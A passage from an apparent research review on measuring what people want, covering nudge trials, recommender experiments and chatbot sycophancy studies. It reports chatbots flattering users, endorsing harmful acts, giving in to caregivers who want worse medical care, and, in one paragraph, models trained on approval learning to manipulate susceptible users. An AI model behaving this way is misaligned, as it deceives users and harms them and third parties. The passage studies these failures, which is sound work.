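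These ratings may overstate the system's accuracy. People often recognize themselves in statements that would fit almost anyone, and one of the accurate "insights" was that a participant pursued many commitments without a single clear focus. Showing people motives inferred from someone else's screen would have been a useful check.

The system could also turn a description into a judgement. It identified one participant's cooking with friends as competing with his research, and presented this as a problem. He agreed that the two competed but not that he should cook less, though the statement made him wonder, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and want users to be able to give feedback. Another participant found some of her results skewed because the system's data on her came only from spring break.

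### When people know the system is learning

All these methods treat behaviour as a sign of what someone wants now, but people also act to influence what a system does next. A Spotify user might skip a song she likes because she doesn't want a week of similar ones. Cen's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms* describes an experiment in which 750 people used a custom music player. The researchers told some that the system learned from likes and dislikes, told others that it learned from how long they listened, and didn't tell the rest what it learned from. They also told half the participants that their behaviour would shape their own recommendations, and the other half that it would only go into general data.

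In one experiment, everyone used the same music player and heard the same songs, but people who had been led to expect personal recommendations used the like and dislike buttons more. So a model that fits people's behaviour on a platform may stop fitting once their beliefs about how it works change.

Strategic behaviour can be useful to a system because it may show what people want their future selves to encounter. For example, Alice might scroll past a burger video she would enjoy because she doesn't want to be shown more of them. A system that infers she dislikes burgers would be mistaken, but it would still give her the feed she wants. The same inference could lead to a poor choice if the system used it to order her dinner.

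### Answers that change

People also give different answers when they have no reason to be strategic. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports a study in which people repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in traits such as life expectancy after the transplant, number of children and past drinking. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each within two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session.

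When people faced the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Those who took longer to decide were somewhat less consistent, so carelessness can't fully explain the inconsistency. Some people came to rely more on the factor that mattered most to them, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each factor.

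These changes made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a separate model on each person's answers, and these models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For most of the sessions used for training, the least stable group's models also made more errors over time. A small language model, GPT-2, trained on everyone's answers together, made more errors than the personal models in every group.

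Predicting people's answers better wouldn't settle which answers to use. Someone who considers eight factors at first and only two by the end may have worked out what matters to her, or may just be tired, so the researchers suggest asking people for their reasons. Even that may not be enough if she gives good reasons both times. In Minecraft, the blueprint determined what counted as helping, so a better model of the builder made a better assistant. There is no equivalent standard for deciding who should get the kidney or whether Alice should have her burger.

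## Field trials of nudges and what they did for people's welfare

Nudges are meant to get people to act as they would on reflection, and researchers have tested them on real employees, patients and shoppers. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues pooled 447 results from 212 publications and found that nudges shifted behaviour by an average of 0.43 standard deviations (*d* = 0.43). If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person who got a nudge did more of the intended behaviour than about two-thirds of those who didn't.

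Two replies in the same journal argued that most of this effect came from *publication bias*, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish trials that worked and drop the rest. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined several corrections for it, and the average effect fell to 0.04. When they used only the most precise result from each study, it was 0.11. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

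The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is easy to misread. Across all nudges, their data were about equally likely whether or not the true average effect was zero, and the most precise results favoured a real effect by about 3 to 1. For nudges that only provide information, the data were 34 times as likely if the average effect was zero as if it was not. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, and Szaszi and colleagues also make an exception for defaults.

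Both replies also found signs that effects vary a lot, so an average near zero doesn't mean that no nudge works. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the pooled results were positive. The main corrections assume that true effects follow a bell curve, so an average near zero implies that almost half of all nudges backfire and that researchers hid most of those failures. But the results would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Replication Index therefore prefers to average only the effects in the intended direction, which gives 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the correction. That average isn't much use to someone planning a nudge, because she can't know beforehand whether hers will work.

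The largest effect in the collection, *d* = 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more on days when it served bigger portions. The figure is so high partly because everyone who finished the main dish got the same score, which reduced the variation that *d* divides by. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. The result counts as a success for nudging, although few of those customers would have asked for help eating more.

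### Trials by government nudge units

Governments have set up teams, often called nudge units, to test these methods in public services. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compares every trial that two large American units had run, including the failures, with trials in academic journals. All the trials measured whether people did something, such as getting a vaccine or paying a fine on time.

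| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

Publication bias inflates the measured effects of nudges more when trials are small. If a letter raises vaccination by 1.4 percentage points, a trial with 484 people per group will usually miss the effect. The trial will find a significant effect only if chance makes the letter look several times better than it is, and journals tend to publish those results. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers wrote up and published only about one in ten trials with no significant result. Correcting for this reduced the average effect in academic trials to 3.2 points, with a wide margin of error.

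In 2020, DellaVigna and Linos thought that publication bias could explain the whole gap between the academics' results and the nudge units' results. In the version of their paper published in 2022, they attributed about 70% of the gap to publication bias and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Academics more often approached people in person or redesigned the choice itself, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails.

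A single paper can also distort an average across 26 trials. One paper reported that telling shoppers organic and regular bananas cost the same raised the organic share from 25% to 76%. The research blog Data Colada found that the researchers hadn't randomly assigned shoppers to be told this, and that dropping the paper lowers the academic average from 8.7 to 6.4 points.

An effect of one or two percentage points therefore seems the most believable estimate for large-scale letters and reminders. It doesn't cover defaults, which nudge units rarely had the power to change and which DellaVigna and Linos left out.

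### Is a small effect worth having?

*The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and prices to compare nudges with price changes that would have the same effect. Nudges cut household electricity use by 4.75% on average. A 1% price rise cuts it by about 0.45%, so matching the average nudge would take a tax of about 11%. By the same method, the average nudge for flu vaccination did about as much as making the vaccine free, though this comparison relies on only nine estimates of how price affects vaccination.

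Nudges changed more behaviour per dollar than taxes or subsidies in all five markets the researchers studied. But the best electricity tax would increase total welfare about seven times as much as the best nudge, because it can change behaviour much more.

To estimate welfare from behaviour, List and colleagues assume in their main results that nudges reduce people's mistakes. Their ranking of policies also holds under some other assumptions, but a nudge can make people do things that aren't good for them, or that have downsides nobody counts. A household that turns its heating down, for example, saves money but has a colder house. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2019) describes a field experiment in which households received reports comparing their energy use with that of other homes. The reports improved welfare, but by less than the usual evaluations suggest, because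 those evaluations ignore the nudge's downsides for the people who receive it.

### Moving the wrong people

*When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) shows that a nudge can shift average behaviour in the right direction and still do harm. Its example is a health warning on sugary drinks. Some buyers pay no attention to their health and drink too much. Others think about it constantly and already drink the right amount for them. If the first group ignores the warning and the second cuts back out of fear, average consumption falls only because people who already drank the right amount now drink too little.

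Suppose the two groups are the same size, and the inattentive buyers overvalue a drink by $2. Under standard assumptions, the harm grows with the square of the error, because a larger error causes more bad purchases and makes the worst ones more harmful.

| | Inattentive buyers' error | Health-conscious buyers' error | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | +$2 | $0 | +$1.00 | 2.0 |
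| Label that moves only the health-conscious | +$2 | −$1 | +$0.50 | 2.5 |
| Label that moves only the inattentive | +$1 | $0 | +$0.50 | 0.5 |

Both labels halve the average error, so they would look the same in an evaluation that measured only average demand, even though one makes people worse off and the other makes them much better off.

The average squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance, which measures how widely people's errors are spread. If a government already taxes the drinks at the ideal rate, the tax offsets the average error, so a label can help only by reducing the spread.

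This method requires an estimate of each person's mistake, so somebody has to decide what she would choose without the mistake. Allcott and colleagues made this estimate differently in two online experiments. In one, 1,267 car owners said what they would pay to lease various cars if petrol were free. The researchers subtracted each person's petrol costs, calculated from the miles they drove and the price they paid, and treated the result as what each car was really worth to them. When the same people then valued the cars with petrol at its normal price, they overvalued the less efficient car by an average of $135 a year.

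Fuel economy labels reduced what people would pay for the car by an average of $59 a year, but the effect varied widely and was no larger for people who made bigger errors. Counting climate damage, the average shift alone would have been worth $4.36 per car per year. The variation cost $4.43, so the labels did very slightly more harm than good.

The other experiment offered 2,619 people choices between sugary and sugar-free drinks, and about a fifth of them received drinks they had chosen. The researchers estimated each person's bias from a nutrition quiz and from whether they said they had sugary drinks "more often than I should". Graphic warnings reduced demand for sugary drinks more than the other labels, but their effect on people who said they "definitely" drank too much was just over a third as large as their effect on everyone else. Taken together, the labels improved welfare slightly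 when sugary drinks were not taxed and reduced it when they were taxed at the ideal rate.

*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a recent review, reports that whether a nudge works depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours. The graphic warnings are an exception that makes this finding less reassuring, because they did least for the people who most clearly wanted to cut down.

On average, participants said they would pay $2 to have a nutrition facts label on a 12-pack and $1 to avoid the graphic warning label, often because it made them feel bad or looked disgusting.

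Allcott and colleagues don't expect their exact figures to hold elsewhere. The car experiment has a clear standard for mistakes, but nobody leased a car. Participants in the drinks experiment chose real drinks, but the standard there is more debatable. An unbiased person in the model knows as much as a dietitian and never thinks she drinks too much, and someone who falls short of that might still be right to enjoy a sugary drink.

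### Automatic enrolment in pensions

Automatic enrolment is the best-known success of nudging. Early studies found that it greatly increases the share of employees who pay into a pension, and later studies tracked the money over a longer period.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. The changes applied only to new employees, so they compared 62,430 people hired in the year afterwards with 55,937 hired in the year before. Their most complete estimate is that these policies raise saving by 0.6% of income. Extrapolating from the first year, as one might from the early research, gives an estimate of 2.6%.

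The effect shrinks for several reasons. Employees who have to sign up for themselves gradually do so and raise their contributions, which closes much of the gap. Many people change jobs before they have a right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and those who leave withdraw 42% of the money in their accounts as cash. Many employees also refuse yearly increases. In a wider group of 21 firms, only 43% accepted the first increase, compared with about 85% in an earlier study. Nine firms is a small sample, but Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in more than 100 American plans, where the gains after one year had shrunk by the third year.

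Unenrolled employees catch up, which suggests that many of them had some idea of how much they wanted to save but were slow to act on it. For them, the default seems mostly to have changed when they started saving. But Choukhmane also found that automatic enrolment makes savings considerably more equal, so it probably matters most for people who would otherwise have kept saving very little.

Putting more money into a pension also doesn't necessarily increase overall saving. Britain introduced automatic enrolment at about 160,000 small employers in a random order, and *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues, 2024) used that order to measure the effects on borrowing. Each extra month of enrolment added £33–39 to the average employee's pension and £7 to debts such as personal loans and overdrafts. This new debt offset about a fifth of the extra saving.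 But fewer people defaulted on loans, so the borrowing doesn't seem to have pushed them into serious trouble.

In *The Effect of Increasing Retirement Saving on Consumption, Balance Sheets, and Welfare*, Choukhmane and Palmer (2025) used British bank records from when minimum pension contributions rose from 2% to 8% of salary. For every £1 taken out of their monthly pay, people cut their spending by 34p and covered the rest from their bank balances and credit cards. People with little money in the bank mostly spent less, while those with plenty moved savings from one account to another.

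Choukhmane and Palmer then apply the same reasoning as Allcott and colleagues. A good policy corrects the mistake of saving too little, so it has to reach people who undersave and get them to spend less now. To identify these people, Choukhmane and Palmer look for those who paid into a pension for years while carrying credit card debt, which is hard to explain if people plan consistently. They estimate that about half of their sample is present-biased.

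In one model, automatic enrolment alone does very little for welfare. Britain's reform, which also set minimum contributions, improved welfare as much as a 0.5% rise in retirement spending would, or a 1.4% rise for present-biased people. The minimums worked better because they mainly affected people who would otherwise have saved less.

Apart from any benefit from redistribution, these gains appear in the model only if the planner treats impatience as a mistake instead of accepting people's own trade-off between now and later. Choukhmane likewise concludes that automatic enrolment improves welfare if the policymaker is paternalistic or cares strongly about redistribution. The pension data can therefore show who saves more and what they give up to do so, but not whether their impatience was a mistake.

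### Personalized nudges

The car experiment gave little evidence that personalization fixes nudges that move the wrong people. One of its labels showed each driver an annual fuel cost calculated from their own mileage and petrol price. It should have worked best on people who drive a lot, since they have the most to save. The effect was slightly larger for them, but the difference could easily be chance, and overall the label did about as well as the standard ones.

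That label used two numbers that drivers had typed in. An AI system could use far more information, but what it learned would depend on how its designers measured success. If it had tested the three drink labels and kept the one that reduced demand most, it would probably have chosen the graphic warning. The researchers estimated that plain nutrition facts did more for welfare, though the difference between the two is uncertain.

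A system that picked a different label for each buyer could have the same problem. It would learn which label each buyer responds to, but the most responsive buyers may be the health-conscious ones who were making no mistake. Besides recording whether people complied, researchers testing such a system would need to estimate each person's mistake before the nudge, for example from the car owners' own fuel costs, and ask people afterwards whether they were glad of the change.

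## Experiments that compare what people choose with what they endorse

A few research teams have recommended news articles to people or had them talk to chatbots, then asked whether they were glad of what they got. Most compare two versions of a system, one that gives people what they are inclined to pick or enjoy and one that gives them something they may value more on reflection. If people favoured the same version by every measure, it wouldn't matter which measure a developer used.

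### Recommending what people would like to want

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran probably the most direct test in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts linking to news articles. For each post, people rated how much they actually wanted to read the article and how much they would ideally want to, and said how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers then trained two sets of models to use a person's reactions to 42 of the posts to predict which of the other ten articles she would most want to read. One set predicted her actual preference and the other her ideal preference.

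The main experiment had 6,488 new participants, and the researchers registered their predictions in advance. Each participant reacted to the 42 posts and then received one recommendation, which was the top "actual" article, the top "ideal" article or a random one. Both kinds of personalized recommendation did better than random ones on every measure. To compare the two, the researchers looked only at the 2,504 people whose top "actual" and "ideal" articles differed. The "ideal" models were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for example, while the "actual" models were more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

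Participants chose between the recommended article and a random one from the ten. All of them then had to read the recommended one, so the researchers could compare everyone's reactions, including those of people who had chosen the random article. Ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
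| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People were keener to read the "actual" article and enjoyed it more, but they felt better off with the "ideal" one. Ten of the researchers' eleven predictions held. They had also predicted that "actual" articles would make people more likely to want similar ones in future, but this didn't happen. Among people who had turned down their recommendation and had to read it anyway, those with an "ideal" article were more interested in reading similar ones. The evidence that this group differed from willing readers was borderline, but such a difference would fit the idea that some people avoid things they would be glad to have read.

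The experiment measured even "actual" preferences by asking people what they wanted, so it compares two kinds of stated preference. Its training data also targeted ideal preferences better than actual ones. The "ideal" article scored 15 points out of 100 higher than the "actual" one on how much people ideally wanted to read it, while the "actual" article scored only 4 points higher on how much people actually wanted to. A platform with years of click data could probably find articles that are much harder to resist, so the loss in engagement could be larger than 12 percentage points.

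Each participant also had to decide what conditions "ideally" implied, such as having more free time or being a more serious person. Some may have given the answer that sounded respectable. Someone who feels she ought to prefer finance tips to gossip has the same reason to say so beforehand as to say afterwards that the tips were time well spent. The researchers didn't check whether anyone's finances improved. Only the choice of what to read had a real consequence for participants, and that choice favoured the "actual" article.

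Recommending a single article can't show how people would respond to months of such recommendations. They might get tired of worthy reading and open the app less, or they might come to like it. The experiment also can't show how often the two preferences conflict in a real feed. For about half the people in the training study, both sets of models picked the same article, even though the researchers had chosen the ten articles partly because people's two ratings of them differed. In a feed with thousands of items, the models would probably pick different ones more often.

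Even with these limits, the result is a problem for developers who assume that people most value what they click most. It is weaker evidence that serving people's ideals makes them better off, because it relies so heavily on their own reports. Khambatta and colleagues recommend giving users more control, for example by letting them ask for more about retirement savings and less celebrity gossip, even if they click more on the gossip. Users could then at least specify what they mean by "ideal".

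### Paying for a better algorithm

If people value a feed that serves them better, companies might be able to sell one. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tested whether people recognize an algorithm that serves them better and what they will pay for it. The 284 participants chose from ranked lists of lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by how much each participant should value them, based on an earlier measure of their attitude to risk. The other also favoured lotteries that cost the platform less. Participants saw ten lists from each algorithm, labelled only "Algorithm 1" or "Algorithm 2".

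Under the biased algorithm, people chose lotteries worth $0.57 less to them on average. They adapted to it, taking the top item 21% of the time, compared with 45% under the algorithm that served them. Each participant then received $1 and could spend it to make one of the algorithms more likely in the last ten rounds. On average they spent $0.14 in favour of the better one, but the amount each person spent was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from that algorithm.

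Schleef concludes that offering people a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect them. This is less certain because the difference in value between the algorithms was never large enough to justify paying for the preferred one. Spending the whole dollar raised the chance of getting that algorithm from 50% to 100%, so if it was worth $0.70 more per round, the extra chance was worth only $0.35. Participants who cared only about money should therefore have spent nothing. They might judge more carefully when the stakes are higher.

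Choosing between an "actual" and an "ideal" feed could be even harder. Schleef's biased algorithm did not benefit the participants, but people may get more enjoyment from a feed that caters to their temptations.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

In chatbots, the conflict between what people like and what is good for them shows up most clearly as *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Early tests mostly checked whether models would accept false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France". *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader form it calls social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. For example, a model that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you"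 is flattering the user even though it disagrees with what they said.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on three sets of messages:

- 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. People endorsed what the writer had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher, or about 87%.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these writers were, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.
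- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47%.

The paper's headline figure is that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans". This appears to be the average of three gaps of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points. For ordinary advice, models endorsed people's actions 87% of the time, more than twice the human rate of 39%.

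These rates can also sound worse than they are, because for ordinary advice and harmful acts they count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. For the harmful acts, that was 1,432 of the 6,560 replies from a typical model. If the model endorsed the act in 47% of those replies, it clearly endorsed about a tenth of all the acts described to it, which is still far too many. The models included GPT-4o and others that are now well behind the best available, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

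### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an approving or disapproving chatbot for eight turns.

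After discussing a conflict of their own, people who used the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where approval raised people's belief that they were right by 1.5 to 2 points. In an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

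People nevertheless rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the approving model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants often called it "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view. This perception may be part of how sycophancy works, since in one experiment sycophancy affected people more when they thought their adviser was objective.

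People rated a reply lower when they were told it came from an AI system, but the reply influenced them just as much. A warm, human-like tone did not change its influence either. But training a model to be warm can change what it tells people. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* that chatbots trained to sound warmer were up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs.

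The main weakness of Cheng and colleagues' experiments is that they have no neutral group, so the 1.04 points combine any increase from approval with any decrease from disapproval. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.

In the live chats about real conflicts, the chatbots also received only one side of the story. Some of the 800 participants may have been right, in which case the disapproving chatbot could have persuaded them to apologize when they had done nothing wrong. The imagined quarrels used a forum's vote to decide who was wrong, which is only a rough standard. The live chats therefore show that a chatbot's approval can change how people judge themselves, but the imagined quarrels are better evidence that it makes their judgement worse.

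Sycophancy may also affect how people see themselves more generally. PsyPost describes three experiments in which a total of 3,285 people discussed political topics such as gun control with a chatbot. Sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to think of themselves as better than average.

### Liking a chatbot and learning from it

Braden Hall and William Hart asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular chatbot with its usual settings. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that people liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot wrote longer replies, explained their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more. Hall and Hart call this cognitive engagement, which differs from the engagement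 that platforms measure.

A long reply isn't necessarily thoughtful, since people may write more just to defend themselves when challenged. A task with a correct answer is a more reliable test of how well people reason. The newsletter Dewey Labs describes an experiment by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths in which 557 people worked on a reasoning problem with an AI assistant. Of those with an unbiased assistant, 29.5% found the answer, compared with 5.9% of those without an unbiased one.

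In both experiments, the ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the deliberately agreeable one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that existing chatbots weren't sycophantic enough to polarize people's choices. These findings could both be true, because a chatbot might be agreeable enough to stop someone from testing a wrong idea but not enough to push different people's decisions apart.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tested whether people like agreeable chatbots only because they haven't tried anything else. It had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, well above the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others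 to say that it gave the most useful advice.

This makes it harder to call their choice a mistake. Someone who is upset after an argument may want to feel understood more than she wants advice, and she may know which she is getting. Nearly half the participants chose one of the other two chatbots, so a developer who made every chatbot agreeable would serve a narrow majority.

Some of the harm may occur outside the conversation. The same paper reports that sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment that followed 12,365 French adults for 28 days. People thought their conversations with chatbots had gone better than they would have with a human, but the chats may have left them lonelier. A rating given at the end of each chat would measure how well people thought it went, but not any loneliness that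 followed.

Treating choices as impulsive and ratings as considered doesn't always work. Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) describes research in which people rated empathetic replies from AI higher than replies from humans and felt more heard by them, but still preferred to receive empathy from a human when given the choice. A developer who trained on those ratings would conclude that people want more AI empathy, while one who watched their choices would conclude the opposite. People may also care who is listening to them, which a rating of the reply doesn't measure.

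Ratings also go wrong when people don't notice what a chatbot is doing. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gave 24 novices problem-solving tasks with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, and most of them didn't recognize the sycophancy. One noticed that the more sycophantic chatbot "just validated my ideas" but thought the wording of the prompts might be the reason. Another refused to believe that the problem was overfitting, where a statistical model fits its training data too closely. The chatbot insisted that it was, and the participant later rated it as unreliable, so training on that rating would have taught the chatbot to give in.

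### When someone else bears the cost

If Alice asks for advice about her father's diet, a chatbot that pleases her may harm him. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in 450 medical situations involving older adults, children or animals. They drew the situations from clinical guidelines and professional reference works, which also gave them a standard for good advice. One AI model played a caregiver, and the model being tested played a doctor or vet. The caregiver began with either a neutral question or a request for a worse form of care, then kept talking for up to five turns.

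When the caregiver was neutral, most models initially gave appropriate advice in 88–96% of cases, while the smallest, Qwen 3 8B, did so in 74%. Mishra and colleagues then counted how often this good advice turned bad. For Claude Sonnet 5, that happened in 19% of cases when the caregiver stayed neutral and in 70% when the caregiver wanted the worse option. Across the six models tested on all three kinds of patient, the caregiver's preference raised this rate by 10 to 51 percentage points.

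Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 7% of cases in its first reply to a caregiver who wanted worse care and in 42% after one more message, so a test that looked only at first replies would have missed most of the failures. In one case, it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, while still stating its medical objections.

The caregiver's manner mattered much less than what the caregiver asked for. Fear, appeals to authority and other styles raised the failure rate by only 2 to 7 points when the caregiver didn't request worse care. But a practical obstacle made a large difference when combined with such a request. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 34% of cases when the caregiver only wanted the worse option, and in 65% when the caregiver also stressed whether the better care was manageable. Some of the failing replies may have been attempts to find a plan that a tired family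 could follow. The judge was supposed to accept other medically sound plans, but it may not always have done so.

In the 112 cases about older adults where the patient could plausibly have asked for advice himself, the effect was about the same whether the patient or an adult child wanted the worse care. A good adviser would usually treat these differently, because a patient can turn down his own treatment in a way that his child can't. The models also often went ahead without asking what the patient wanted, so they seem to have responded to whoever was talking.

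The figures probably overstate how often such failures happen in real conversations. The simulated caregivers were persistent, and scoring stopped at the first bad reply, so a model that corrected itself in the next message still counted as failing. An AI judge did the scoring, though two medical trainees who assessed 60 conversations also found more failures when the caregiver wanted worse care. No real caregivers took part, so the experiment can't show whether people would follow the advice.

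Developers can reduce some of this agreement quite easily. Lee cites Georgia Tech simulations in which an instruction not to simply agree cut replies that endorsed delusions by 73.8%. But a chatbot that stops agreeing with someone may start trying to change her mind, which has its own risks.

### Chatbots that try to change minds

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A chatbot then argued against that evidence for three rounds. People's belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker assessed a sample of the chatbot's claims and found nearly all of them true.

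This is a good example of serving people as they would be with better information. The researchers chose the direction of change, so the aim is somewhat paternalistic. But the chatbot gave people accurate evidence that bore on their own reasons, which is not manipulation on most accounts. Presenting evidence this way is also fairly close to the exposure to facts that Brandt thought a rational desire should survive. The method works best where there are facts to present, and would help much less in deciding whether Alice should care more about health than about burgers.

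*Designed to Agree* describes two experiments by Hruschka and Appel in which 1,035 American adults discussed their strongest political views with a chatbot that challenged them. One version was blunt. Another hedged and acknowledged the other person's view, and a third did both and also asked questions and paraphrased what people had told it. People who talked to the third version ended up with significantly less extreme views. So a chatbot can disagree with people and still make them feel heard.

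However, the same skills could serve any cause, and a campaign could use the same patient listening to win votes. Moving someone towards the political centre is an improvement only if her original view was too extreme, and in politics there is often no agreed way to tell.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied what makes chatbots persuasive, using 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Further training for persuasion and better instructions made the models much more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

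Costello and colleagues' chatbot was accurate, but Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that developers can't count on accuracy when they optimize for persuasion. Few people can check a dozen claims in the middle of a conversation. Someone misled by false claims may endorse her new view as sincerely as Bob did after he became a conspiracy theorist, so researchers need to check the claims too.

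### What training on approval can teach

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance how the chatbot would behave. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, instead trained models on approval from simulated users and observed what the models learned. The models could learn to manipulate users when doing so earned approval. Even when only a small minority of users were susceptible, models could learn to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

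This is a worse version of the problem with drink labels. Labels influence the wrong buyers by accident, but training on approval rewards a model for finding the people it can influence most easily. An average like the ones Cheng and colleagues report could look fine even if a few users had a very different experience. Testers would need to include the kinds of people most at risk and look at their conversations separately.

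Experiments with simulated users can show that training may produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so in practice. The general link between approval and flattery is better supported. For example, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it made the model too flattering.

### What each design can detect

To detect entrenchment, researchers usually have to go back to people later, and they also need some standard for what counts as a mistake. The experiments differ a lot on both.

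| Experiment | Standard for a good result | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Khambatta and colleagues, news articles | Participants' own ratings | Just after one article |
| Cheng and colleagues, real conflicts | None beyond the participant's own account | Just after one chat |
| Batista and Griffiths, reasoning | The correct answer | In the same session |
| Mishra and colleagues, medical advice | Clinical guidelines | Fifth turn of a simulated chat |
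| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | Evidence about the theory | Two months later |

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people became surer of what they already thought and less willing to approach the person most likely to correct them, which could be the start of entrenchment. But the experiment couldn't detect whether some of them calmed down and apologized a week later. The table's best evidence of a lasting effect comes from a chatbot that corrected people, though that may reflect what researchers chose to follow up more than any difference in how long the two effects last.

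Manipulation is harder to detect because it depends on how the influence works as well as on its result. On some accounts, sycophancy is manipulation. It can exploit people's wish to be right, and many people mistake it for objectivity. But a person who knowingly asks for sympathy and gets it hasn't been tricked.

Researchers could separate these cases by extending *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which participants chose whether a future conversation would use the same chatbot or a different one, knowing that the choice would take effect for 1% of them. Researchers could offer that choice again after explaining how each chatbot had been instructed. If most people who had picked the flattering chatbot then switched, their first choice probably depended on not knowing how it had been instructed. If most kept it, they would seem to want the flattery, and a developer who removed it would need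 a paternalistic reason.

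## Evidence from feeds and assistants in use

Feeds and chatbots already learn from what people do, so researchers can check how much that behaviour differs from what people say they want. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or stay on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people wanted the tweets that this kind of ranking gave them.

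In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Comparing the two sets separates the algorithm's effect from each user's own decisions about whom to follow. The users then answered the same questions about every tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

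The table shows how many standard deviations separated the tweets the algorithm chose from the most recent ones. With a difference of 0.47, the average tweet the algorithm chose would typically score higher than about two-thirds of the recent ones.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| How much the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

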